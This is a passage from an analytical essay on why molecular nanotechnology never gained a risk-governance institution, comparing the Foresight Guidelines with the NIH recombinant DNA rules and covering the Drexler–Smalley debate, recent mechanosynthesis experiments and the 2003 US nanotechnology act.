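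Jacobstein presented version 5 in October 2005, and version 6 followed on 6 April 2006. By then Drexler and Phoenix had argued that factories would not need free-living replicators, so Jacobstein revised the guidelines' main distinction. Version 6 separates autonomous replicators, which carry both the machinery and the instructions to copy themselves, from replicating systems that depend on outside control. It called for manufacturers to avoid autonomous replicators but allowed for controlled replicating systems in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. Jacobstein also dropped the word "molecular" from the title and wrote more about the toxicity of nanomaterials, which he expected existing workplace and environmental regulators to handle.

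### How the safeguards would work

The guidelines relied mainly on limits built into the machine. In a broadcast architecture, a replicator carries no blueprint and instead receives encrypted instructions step by step from a computer elsewhere. A machine that escapes, or whose transmitter is switched off, lacks the instructions to copy itself. In a "vitamin" architecture, the machine needs a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature. An escaped machine might run for a while, but it and any copies would stop when the supply ran out.

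For machines that might still have to store a blueprint, the drafters proposed encrypting it so that a single copying error would scramble the whole decoded text. A small copying error in a living cell may produce a slightly different organism that survives and reproduces, but in the encrypted machine it would produce nonsense, and the line would end instead of evolving. Version 3.7 also called for audit trails and proposed programming termination dates into devices.

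These ideas closely resemble the biologists' use of biological containment. But the biologists had set a maximum survival rate for foreign DNA in weakened bacteria and could test a strain against it. The Foresight drafters set no such figure and had no machine to test. Jacobstein's conference abstract, *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, listed questions he planned to address, including the safeguards' technical strengths and weaknesses and whether the guidelines were right to assume that self-replicating assemblers were feasible.

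The safeguards would also do little against someone who chose to leave them out. Jacobstein conceded in version 6 that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He proposed an "immune system" of defensive machines, but this was almost as speculative as the danger, since those machines might themselves need to replicate.

### The biologists' rules as a precedent

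In version 6, Jacobstein discussed the NIH Guidelines under the heading "Successful Precedent". He acknowledged that molecular machines would differ from bacteria as a Boeing 747 differs from a sparrow, but thought the biologists had shown that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". He especially admired that privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review although they did not have to. The two sets of rules differ most in how anyone would apply them.

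| Question | NIH Guidelines | Foresight Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Institutions that take NIH money for recombinant DNA work | Nobody |
| Who checks? | A biosafety committee at each institution, with NIH above it | The developer, who fills in its own scorecard |
| Who can allow an exception? | NIH | Version 4 allows replicators in "approved" circumstances but names no one to approve them |
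| What follows a breach? | NIH can suspend or end an award, or require prior approval for all the institution's recombinant projects | Nothing, unless governments, insurers or markets choose to impose a penalty |
| How do the rules change? | Since 1978, by published proposal, public discussion, committee vote and official decision | The author revises the text after inviting comments |

Companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily, and Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, noted that standard licensing agreements even called for compliance. But they were joining a system that was already compulsory for NIH-funded laboratories. A nanotechnology company in 2000 had no committee it could submit a design to.

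The drafters knew that enforcement was missing. In version 3.7 they wrote that the guidelines would eventually have to be specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework, and suggested laboratory certification, random inspections, insurance requirements and stiff penalties. This passage appears almost unchanged in version 6. Over six years the drafters revised the technical advice several times but brought none of these ideas closer to use.

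### Three other proposals

Reynolds wanted to rely on professional norms. He thought a ban would drive research underground and a military monopoly would make the technology more dangerous and less reliable, so he rejected both. He preferred modest regulation alongside open civilian research. He called biotechnology the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century, and attributed that success largely to professional culture and expectations. If most people in a field hold good values, he argued, they will notice misconduct that a government inspector would miss. He also hoped that a well-considered text would restrain Congress if alarming publicity led it to legislate in a hurry.

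Reynolds's account of biotechnology gives too little weight to NIH's control of grants, which let it penalize Martin Cline for his unauthorized gene-therapy experiments. His reliance on professional norms also fits awkwardly with his view that the main danger from nanotechnology was deliberate abuse, since people who intend harm are the least likely to respect such norms. But Reynolds also accepted that government could regulate laboratories for safety, and he considered licences and export controls, though he expected determined offenders to evade them.

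The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), the small think tank where Phoenix was director of research, wanted a new international body. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), its executive director, Mike Treder, conceded, "We don't need it today". But he said a worldwide arrangement might take twenty years to create, and the technology could arrive sooner. He argued elsewhere that last-minute policy would probably be ineffective and might make the problems worse.

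The case for starting early depends heavily on when assemblers are expected to arrive. If governments had begun in 2003 and taken the full twenty years, they would have finished in 2023, when there was still no assembler to regulate. The center's warning was reasonable given how fast it expected the technology to develop, but few governments will spend two decades negotiating over a machine that most scientists doubt can be built.

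The lawyer Martine Rothblatt proposed the most complete institution in a July 2005 lecture. She noticed that the Foresight drafters considered self-replication unnecessary and unlikely, yet devoted nearly half of their guidelines to it. Her alternative was a treaty organization called IntelRep, with the exclusive right to make self-replicating machines anywhere in the world. Countries would own shares in it and buy its products. In return, they would have to prosecute anyone at home who broke the monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse. IntelRep could even release replicators into the open, which the Foresight Guidelines forbade, for instance to limit the damage from a natural disaster.

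Unlike the Foresight drafters, Rothblatt included an incentive to join, since a country that stayed out would lose access to the products. Governments might well have accepted inspections to get such valuable products, but the products did not exist, so access to them could not be withheld.

### One supporter, and no seventh version

Zyvex, the company that wanted to build assemblers, became the first corporate supporter of the guidelines in June 2000. The endorsement was not very independent, since Merkle and Freitas both worked there. Zyvex's president, Jim Von Ehr, saw that the guidelines lacked a means of enforcement. He urged grant-making agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow them before funding advanced work. This was essentially the NIH method, and there is no sign that any agency adopted it. The guidelines came closest to law in 2003, when their wording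 helped shape an amendment to a House bill, but the final act left out the passage.

Jacobstein explained the poor response in one sentence of version 6: "Explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult." This is plausible, since a company selling nanotubes had little to gain by signing a document about runaway replicators. Jacobstein still believed the group had met its broader goal of starting a useful discussion. He had presented the guidelines at a National Academy of Sciences workshop and at Aspen Institute seminars, and a colleague, David Forrest, cited them at a Senate committee meeting on the day version 6 came out.

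James Lewis, who had put version 6 on the Foresight Institute's website, later gave a blunter explanation. Lewis (2009) argued that biologists at Asilomar had to show that they could use an existing technique safely and that the public could trust them to regulate themselves. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still a visionary proposal that most scientists doubted, and none of the work needed over the next decade was held up by a lack of rules about escaping replicators. The biologists had accepted strict rules partly because the rules let them go back to work, but a laboratory gained nothing by adopting the nanotechnology guidelines.

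When Christine Peterson announced version 6, she invited comments for the next version. No later version seems to have appeared, and Lewis still treated the 2006 text as current in December 2009. Zyvex is the only known corporate supporter of the guidelines.

The Foresight Institute had meanwhile turned to technical standards. In July 2005 it joined the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on nanotechnology. Its representative, Forrest, worked first on measurement and later on terminology. ISO had a separate group for health, safety and the environment, but the institute thought terminology work was the best way to keep attention on molecular machine systems. In *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, written around 2008, Forrest described the process as glacial, noting that after three years ISO had not yet ratified a definition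 of "nanotechnology". The institute has since widened its programme to include biotechnology, neurotechnology and AI.

### The five tests

The Foresight Guidelines clearly pass only one of the five tests for a risk-governance institution: an identifiable body issued them. They come close on revision, because anyone could comment and critics such as Joy did change the text. But the drafters never wrote down who would decide on changes or when, and the revisions stopped in 2006. The rules bound nobody. Even Zyvex only stated its support publicly and did not commit to accept inspection. Funders, insurers and governments could all have pressed developers to comply, and the drafters or their supporters appealed to each of them, but none agreed to do it. The guidelines also fail the test of outlasting their founders, because there was never a working system to continue.

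When the participants voted for the Asilomar statement, it too would have failed most of these tests, but the RAC turned it into interim rules the next day. No official body did the same for the Foresight Guidelines in the six years they were under revision.

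## Field maturity: a working technique against a projected one

If an official body had taken up the Foresight Guidelines in 2000, it would have had no experiments to review. According to the field-maturity explanation, this is the main reason why none did. The argument has three premises:

1. People build safety institutions only when there is present work to permit or forbid.
2. Recombinant DNA research included such work by 1973.
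3. Molecular nanotechnology has never included such work.

If the premises are true, molecular nanotechnology could not have gained a risk-governance institution. They do not show that recombinant DNA research had to gain one, because a field may need present work to gain an institution and still not gain one. Biologists were already working with tumour viruses when they held the first Asilomar meeting in 1973. Some containment rules for those viruses existed, but Grace found that biologists had hardly dealt with the laboratory hazards of natural organisms by 1975. Maturity therefore explains why nanotechnology gained no institution better than it explains why recombinant DNA research did.

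### The experiments biologists could already do

Grace looked for signs that the Asilomar participants had prepared for risks fifteen or more years away, and found very few. David Baltimore told her they spent little time on dangers more than five years off, because they were busy with what was already possible. Paul Berg remembered some talk of the long term, but only about benefits. The precautions the participants recommended, and the experiments they wanted deferred, all seem to have concerned work biologists could already do. Some of this evidence is recollection from forty years later, and Grace calls parts of it weak, but she found nothing substantial to contradict it.

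The biologists also had almost no warning. Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient joining methods of 1972, and Grace found no earlier safety research on recombinant DNA for the organizers to draw on. Nanotechnology's advocates had discussed safeguards for thirteen years before they started drafting. If forethought produced institutions, they should have done better than the biologists.

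The biologists did not have better evidence of harm either. Participants often called the risks speculative, and many thought them improbable and hard to estimate, much as critics described grey goo. But only the biologists had a working technique, and by Grace's account somebody had already made at least one organism that might be dangerous.

The first premise applies better to founding an institution than to extending one. The RAC could prepare for human gene transfer years before the first authorized trial because it already had members, a budget and a reason to meet.

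### Lewis's comparison

In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, a paper for a 2009 workshop, James Lewis observes that no nanotechnology research was waiting for rules about escaping machines, which supports the third premise. Lewis had helped publish the Foresight Guidelines, so he had no obvious motive to belittle them.

He concluded from Asilomar that people will not seriously discuss a technology's dangers until they agree that it exists or is "at least very likely to develop soon". He expected this process to take decades for nanotechnology, perhaps like the effort to get societies to face climate change. He advised advocates to publicize technical progress first, then hold Asilomar-like meetings on specific problems as the technology became more credible. He also suggested following open-source 3D printers that can make some of their own parts, as an early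 model of self-replicating machines. This was a clever way to practise on existing technology, but these printers pose few of the same problems because a person has to assemble each copy.

Lewis's rule rests mainly on one case, and it is looser than the first premise. It allows people to act before a technique works if they confidently expect it to work soon. In 2009 nanotechnology met neither condition, since nobody had built an assembler and most scientists doubted the idea. If leading chemists had announced in 2000 that assemblers were ten years away, governments might have acted without waiting for one. Scientific opinion may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of maturity.

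### A hazard that changed on paper

The danger the Foresight drafters were writing about also kept changing. By Lewis's account, people recognized as early as 1988 that accidental runaway assemblers were a red herring. Between 1992 and 1999 it also became clear that free-moving assemblers would be a very inefficient way to manufacture anything. A free-moving assembler has to carry its own instructions, find its own materials and make all its own parts, while a factory can divide these tasks among specialized machines that are fixed in place and supplied from outside.

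Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that developers can avoid all risk of accidental runaway replication, because an efficient factory never needs a device with the extra abilities of a grey-goo robot. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

The paper left little purpose for the guidelines' central rule, which prohibited replicators that could multiply in a natural environment. The rule could still apply to someone who built one on purpose. Phoenix has argued that somebody will probably try this eventually, but such a person would ignore a voluntary guideline.

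Phoenix and Drexler listed other dangers that would remain: new weapons, abrupt shifts of economic and political power, and environmental damage from very large-scale production. Laboratory containment would do little about these, because they would come from factories working as intended. Drexler later suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could limit factories to a range of products that excludes weapons. That might work for factories on general sale, but someone would still have to stop other people from building unrestricted ones.

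Biologists also revised their view of the danger, but they did it by testing bacteria, and NIH could then lower a containment level by a definite amount. The nanotechnologists revised theirs by redesigning a machine that did not exist, and a later design could change the danger again. An immature field therefore lacks demand for rules, and its rule-makers also have trouble knowing what to require.

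### Two reviews of feasibility

In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council published its findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. In self-assembly, parts join up on their own, as proteins and RNA do when they form a ribosome in a test tube. The council's committee found it feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity, but not for very complex products, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each joining step fails once in a thousand times, a product that needs a thousand steps will be flawless about 37 per cent of the time, but one that needs ten thousand steps will be flawless only about once in 22,000 attempts.

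The committee also considered Drexler's factories, although Congress had not asked about them directly. To make large objects, such factories would need very low error rates, very high speeds and almost perfect energy efficiency. Drexler had calculated that they could meet these requirements, and the committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations. But it had few experiments to check them against, and it noted that the necessary tools did not exist. It concluded that the attainable speed, accuracy and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

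The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and with studies of space elevators. The comparison was fair and not especially hostile. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Christine Peterson, in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, called the committee's report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" and hoped federal money would follow.

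The same committee took a different approach to nanomaterials that people were already handling. In the full review, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*, it said that nobody could yet rigorously assess their risks but that some precautions for workers and the public were prudent anyway. It cited Asilomar as an example of acting before scientists are certain of harm.

Open Philanthropy examined the subject about a decade later and found no focused American research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version able to pose substantial risks might be possible within ten years, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer. More than ten years have passed without such a version, but the forecast remains untested because its conditions were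 not met.

### The technology in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company in Ottawa, has since carried out experiments of the kind the committee wanted. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to the event announcement *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who both worked on the Foresight Guidelines, co-wrote the company's main papers.

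The company's method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp metal tip. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so the tip is an unreliable chemical tool. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the tip with a flat silicon chip, where the building takes place. Tall molecules designed for the task stand on the opposite surface, and each can map the chip and react with it. The group used them to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

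Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add atoms. They worked at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C, and placed carbon two atoms at a time:

- They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site.
- They stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, which exposed a pair of carbon atoms.
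- They switched off the voltage and moved the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
- They pulled the chip away, which broke the carbon's bond to the tool and left the pair on the chip.
- They moved the chip over a fresh molecule to inspect the result.

The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X and added second pairs on top of first ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step, which completed two such chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

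These are impressive results for chemistry, but at 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only about once in a thousand tries. Correcting errors along the way could help. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that add carbon with tools that remove silicon. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from the cryonics organization Biostasis, the team's redesigned removal tool worked in all 163 reported operations, and the team used a second operation to clear away a stray atom left by the first. Biostasis has reason to be enthusiastic, because it hopes such tools will one day repair frozen patients. It argues that the experiments support Drexler on the central point of his dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley, but it also concludes that this is "not yet molecular manufacturing".

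Drexler's 1992 design, which called for building a one-kilogram object in under three hours, is still very far from being realized. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and the X contains 18. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Merkle and Freitas founded, the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to a working factory dates from 2025.

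Other laboratories are improving related techniques. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have trained an AI system to move individual molecules into place. In DNA nanotechnology, strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes. The unsigned newsletter *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) lists new design rules for faster folding and higher yields.

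Protein design has changed most. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that machine learning has removed the obstacle that blocked his preferred route for forty years. That route begins with designing proteins, which was very hard until programs such as AlphaFold appeared. He still expects a long chain of further developments, with several more generations of materials and devices.

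If the protein route succeeds, the first steps towards an assembler may not need a new institution. Laboratories usually make a designed protein by putting a synthetic gene into cells. The NIH Guidelines, which biologists wrote for bacteria, already cover such genes, although they exempt many low-risk experiments. The guidelines would stop being useful once the machines no longer depended on cells.

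These results mean that the third premise needs more careful wording. Researchers have positioned single atoms for decades, so some present work has existed, but none of it could cause the harm that the Foresight drafters feared. The biologists' first working technique already produced something that multiplied, whereas nanotechnology would become dangerous only after long development.

### Whether an institution was needed

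One objection to the comparison is that nothing went wrong in nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy judged that atomically precise manufacturing did not yet pose a significant risk, and thought policy research might be better delayed until scientists agreed more about feasibility. An institution founded in 2000 would have had no machines to inspect for the next quarter-century. It would probably have enforced a ban on free-living replicators, which the field's own theorists soon considered a side issue.

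This argument is largely persuasive about what people should have done, but it does not explain what they did, because institutions sometimes appear where they are not needed. Biologists acquired a standing system of committees even though the dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be close to nonexistent.

Waiting is also safe only if there will be enough warning. The biologists needed three years to get from the Gordon Conference to the first NIH Guidelines, and another two and a half to get a procedure for changing them. The experts Open Philanthropy consulted thought a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project. But that requires people to keep watching, and *Steps to Designing AI-Empowered Nanotechnology* (Umbrello 2019) observed that scholarship on molecular manufacturing had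 "nearly ceased" over the previous decade. The paper offered new design guidelines for the technology, although there was still no machine to apply them to twenty years after the Monterey workshop.

A small, inexpensive monitoring effort would have addressed most of the concern. It may be more useful now than in 2006, since Drexler expects AI to determine how fast design advances from now on. If he is right, the field's slow progress so far is a poor guide to how much warning there will be.

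### Timing and form

A different objection is that maturity explains when an institution appears but not what kind. A working technique in 1973 could have led to a voluntary code, a licensing agency or a criminal law, but it led to a committee at a funding agency, with local committees below it. Grace thinks the cooperation of funders, the threat of legislation and the small size of the field were among the factors that shaped the outcome, and none of these follows from biologists' ability to join DNA.

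Most of this objection is correct, but maturity did influence the content of the rules. NIH could grade containment from P1 to P4 because there were experiments to grade, and local committees could review protocols because researchers had protocols to submit. Jacobstein had no experiments or protocols to work from when he rewrote the Foresight Guidelines in 2004, so his scorecards mostly covered policies and intentions. Maturity helps explain why the NIH rules were specific and testable and the Foresight Guidelines were not, but it does not explain why NIH was willing to withhold money from people who disobeyed.

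The carbon experiments in Ottawa may eventually show whether a working technique is enough to make a funder act. The Canadian government helped pay for them through its Strategic Innovation Fund, so a public funder could now attach safety conditions to molecular nanotechnology, as NIH did to recombinant DNA. At present it would have little to forbid, because a tool that places two carbon atoms in a vacuum near absolute zero cannot copy itself or escape. The test will come if the company learns to make tools that build other tools, because the field will then have existing work to regulate, as biology did in 1973.

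## Scientific standing and the fight over the word "nanotechnology"

A working technique gives people something to regulate, but the researchers who use it also have to take warnings about it seriously. They are more likely to do so when the warnings come from people whose judgement they already respect. Scientific standing here means recognition by the field whose work the rules would limit, and fame in another field counts for little. Bill Joy was a celebrated computer scientist when he called for relinquishment in 2000, but chemists had no professional reason to defer to him about chemistry.

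### Who signed in 1974, and who voted no in 1975

The historian Krimsky wrote that the list of signers of the moratorium letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology" (quoted in Grace). Their standing came more from their research than from prizes. Three of the five organizers of the 1975 meeting won Nobel Prizes, but only after the meeting: David Baltimore later that year, Paul Berg in 1980 and Sydney Brenner in 2002. The signers were also asking for limits on experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, so nobody could easily dismiss them as outsiders.

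Some scientists in the field dissented. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon turned firmly against it. Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against bacteria with foreign genes, so they posed little risk to the public. At Asilomar, Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg voted against the organizers' statement.

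These three opponents were eminent but failed to block the rules, partly because they were so heavily outnumbered. It probably also mattered that they were disputing whether the experiments were dangerous enough to justify the rules, while everyone accepted that the experiments were possible.

### One word, several fields

Expert opinion leaned the other way on molecular nanotechnology. Its advocates also shared the name "nanotechnology" with the people they hoped to guide, a problem the biologists never had.

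A Japanese engineer apparently coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, but the public learned it from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, according to the science-policy scholars Bennett and Sarewitz. Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) showed that the word already had several meanings. Drexler used it for his assemblers, while Howard Craighead, who directed a national fabrication laboratory at Cornell, used it for making ever smaller devices with the chip industry's methods. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it described what synthetic organic chemists already did.

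The word then became valuable. By Bennett and Sarewitz's count, the number of National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in their titles rose from a few tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003. The federal nanotechnology programme received $422 million in 2001, and President Bush asked for $847 million for 2004, according to the economics website Econlib.

Drexler had helped create this interest. The historian McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, describes a June 1992 Senate hearing at which Drexler told Al Gore that molecule-by-molecule control could become the basis of cleaner manufacturing. McCray credits Drexler and his allies with bringing the subject to policymakers' attention, which prepared the way for more conventional research programmes.

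The scientists who wanted to run those programmes worked hard to distance themselves from him. The chemist David Jones, reviewing a popular book on the subject, wrote that unless enthusiasts answered the scientific questions, nanotechnology would remain "just another exhibit in the freak-show" of optimistic forecasting. In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, set out to rid the field of exaggerated claims and make a realistic version a national priority. According to McCray, scientists needed someone from outside the fringe to present the vision to win federal money.

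Drexler responded by calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" and did not insist on keeping the word "nanotechnology" for it. When the journalist Howard Lovy asked him in 2003 whether Intel's newest chips counted as nanotechnology, Drexler said they did, according to the Foresight Institute. He only wanted people to notice that the word's meaning had changed. The new term was a reasonable attempt to reduce confusion, but it also made it easier for the people in charge of "nanotechnology" to treat his machines as outside their subject.

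### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. MIT Technology Review described him as one of the country's most respected chemists and the director of a new $33 million nanotechnology centre. He had campaigned for years for a national research programme. He had not always been hostile to Drexler, and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology.

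Smalley set out his objections in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). According to its subtitle, the robots Drexler envisaged would "never" arrive. In the same issue, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides also doubted mechanical assemblers. He thought biology and chemistry were better guides to building small machines than mechanical engineering, according to *The Evolution of Nanomachinery* (csy, 2001), a reader's summary on Slashdot.

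Smalley made two arguments against a robot that builds things atom by atom:

- **Fat fingers.** Several atoms take part in a chemical reaction, all very close together, and the robot would need a finger to control each one. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would be too big to fit into the space.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom that a finger picks up may bond to the finger, and then the robot cannot let go of it in the right place.

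Researchers at IBM had already moved individual atoms, spelling the company's name with 35 atoms of xenon. But xenon hardly bonds to anything, so this did not show how to solve the "sticky fingers" problem, in which more reactive atoms such as carbon stick to the tool moving them.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, which the Foresight Institute sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do, rather than handle atoms one at a time. He later added that the atoms in a molecule need no fingers to hold them because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

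This was a good answer to Smalley's original objections. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the open letter and three further letters, in which the two men moved on to harder questions.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones or correct errors. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel, aluminium or crystals of silicon. Smalley wrote that if Drexler wanted to do without water, he was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

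**Drexler replied that position can replace the solvent.** He designed his factories to work without water, enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the molecules together. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, and chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the right product. A machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by never letting the wrong parts meet. Other atoms fixed near the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst. Drexler expected such a machine to carry out a million or more steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose to build something else.

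In his last letter, Smalley accepted that two molecules will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". During a reaction, many atoms have to move together along a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. The arm would therefore need a complicated structure around the molecules to guide them, much like an enzyme, and this structure would need a liquid. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably without such a structure.

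He also described a talk he had given to about 700 students near Houston. He had read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Most of the students were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley won the debate. Smalley began by attacking a machine that Drexler had not proposed, but his later argument was much better. Drexler's case depended on calculations, and he had not shown that enough different reactions would work. Researchers in Ottawa have since placed carbon on silicon in a vacuum, so Smalley was wrong to think that any such system needs a liquid. But only a few reactions of this kind have been demonstrated, and a factory would need many more.

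Observers at the time disagreed about the result. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced that the critics had suffered a setback. Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis (2004) that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he published his technical analysis. In *If biology is so smart*, the physicist Richard Jones noted that Smalley got much attention because of his Nobel Prize. Jones also joked that half the world thought *Nanosystems* was the best book ever written and the other half thought it was rubbish.

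People who wanted rules had to win the debate, because chemists would accept limits only if they believed in the danger. If the debate was inconclusive, chemists could carry on as before.

### How the study of molecular manufacturing disappeared

Drexler had ended his open letter by asking Smalley to support an independent scientific review. Christine Peterson had made the same request when she testified before the House Science Committee on 9 April 2003. On 1 May the committee added two studies to a bill on federal nanotechnology research, both by voice vote, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Representative Wu proposed a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Representative Sherman proposed one on safety. The House passed the bill six days later by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's legislative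 summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), had different wording.

| Study | House bill, May 2003 | Final act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Is molecular manufacturing feasible? If so, when might it arrive, and what research would it need? | Is "molecular self-assembly" feasible for making materials and devices? |
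| Safety | Standards or guidelines for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, encryption, defensive technologies and other topics | Much the same list, without the distribution of molecular manufacturing |

Chemists already knew that self-assembly was possible, so the new feasibility question was nearly pointless as written. But Congress kept most of the safety study, whose topics closely follow the Foresight Guidelines, so any effort to remove all of Drexler's ideas was incomplete. As a result, Congress asked whether self-replicating machines needed rules without directly asking whether anyone could build them.

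Tim Harper and Paul Holister, of the consultancy Cientifica, first assumed that the drafters had confused self-assembly with assemblers. Lovy argued in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) that the change was deliberate, because the House bill had used the right term. Harper and Holister soon admitted that their explanation had been naive.

The NanoBusiness Alliance had been lobbying on the legislation. It was the first and largest nanotechnology trade association, and the main advocate of a federal clearinghouse for commercial information, according to Government Executive's *New science bill resolves key House, Senate disputes* (2003). Nathan Tinker, its executive vice president, later told Lovy that the group's leaders had spoken to Senator John McCain's staff that autumn, calling the House's feasibility study troublesome and urging the government to concentrate on technologies that might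 reach the market within about fifteen years. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collected this account with other reactions to the law.

The Alliance's executive director, Mark Modzelewski, gave a different reason. In a *US News* interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said "there was no interest in the legitimate scientific community", or in the end in Congress, in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". He also doubted that the new study would cover molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study". In a separate article, he ridiculed people who believed that "some devious cabal" had removed the original study.

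By Tinker's account, the Alliance, a trade association, objected to part of a bill, which is ordinary lobbying that required no conspiracy. He says its stated motive was a better return on public money. His account does not establish who wrote the new wording, or whether McCain's staff acted because of the Alliance. The objection and the change are on record, and the link between them is a reasonable inference.

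The new wording mattered less than either side expected, because the National Research Council's committee considered Drexler's factories anyway in its 2006 review. But Keiper later wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal research funding had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the committee recommended.

### Did the critics fear for their funding?

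In his essay *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler gave his explanation for why scientists had turned against him. He argued that researchers from many fields had used the excitement about molecular machines to win money for unrelated work. In his account, they then feared that the public would worry about the dangers, so they tried to narrow the meaning of "nanotechnology" to exclude the idea that had made the word famous.

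The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers depend on a programme that carries the name "nanotechnology".
2. The public associates the name with runaway machines, especially after Joy's article and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*.
3. If scientists admit that such machines are possible, opponents may demand restrictions on the whole programme.
4. If scientists call the machines impossible, there is nothing to restrict.

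The law professor Lawrence Lessig partly blamed politics. Foresight Institute's *Lawrence Lessig on efforts to stamp out MNT research* quotes him as writing that science becomes irrational "because we can't imagine government as rational". On this view, scientists who expected politicians to panic had a reason to keep quiet about remote dangers.

Baum reported that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley said in 2000 that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the subject and that the federal programme should go forward. In a government report on the social effects of nanotechnology, he called the robots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*.

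Smalley clearly cared about the programme's reputation. The more serious charge, that this concern shaped his scientific judgement, is an inference, and the dates count against it. In November 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* quoted a scientist, almost certainly Smalley, as saying "The two problems I often talk about are fat fingers and sticky fingers". This was more than two years before Joy's article, so he can't have invented the objections to limit the damage from it. He may still have been motivated by funding, because he was probably already campaigning for a national programme by then.

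The simpler view is that chemists rejected Drexler's idea because of the chemistry. They know from experience how often reactions give the wrong product, and he was promising almost perfect reliability without any experiments to support it. David Jones and Whitesides were sceptical too, and Jones published his criticism years before the federal programme began.

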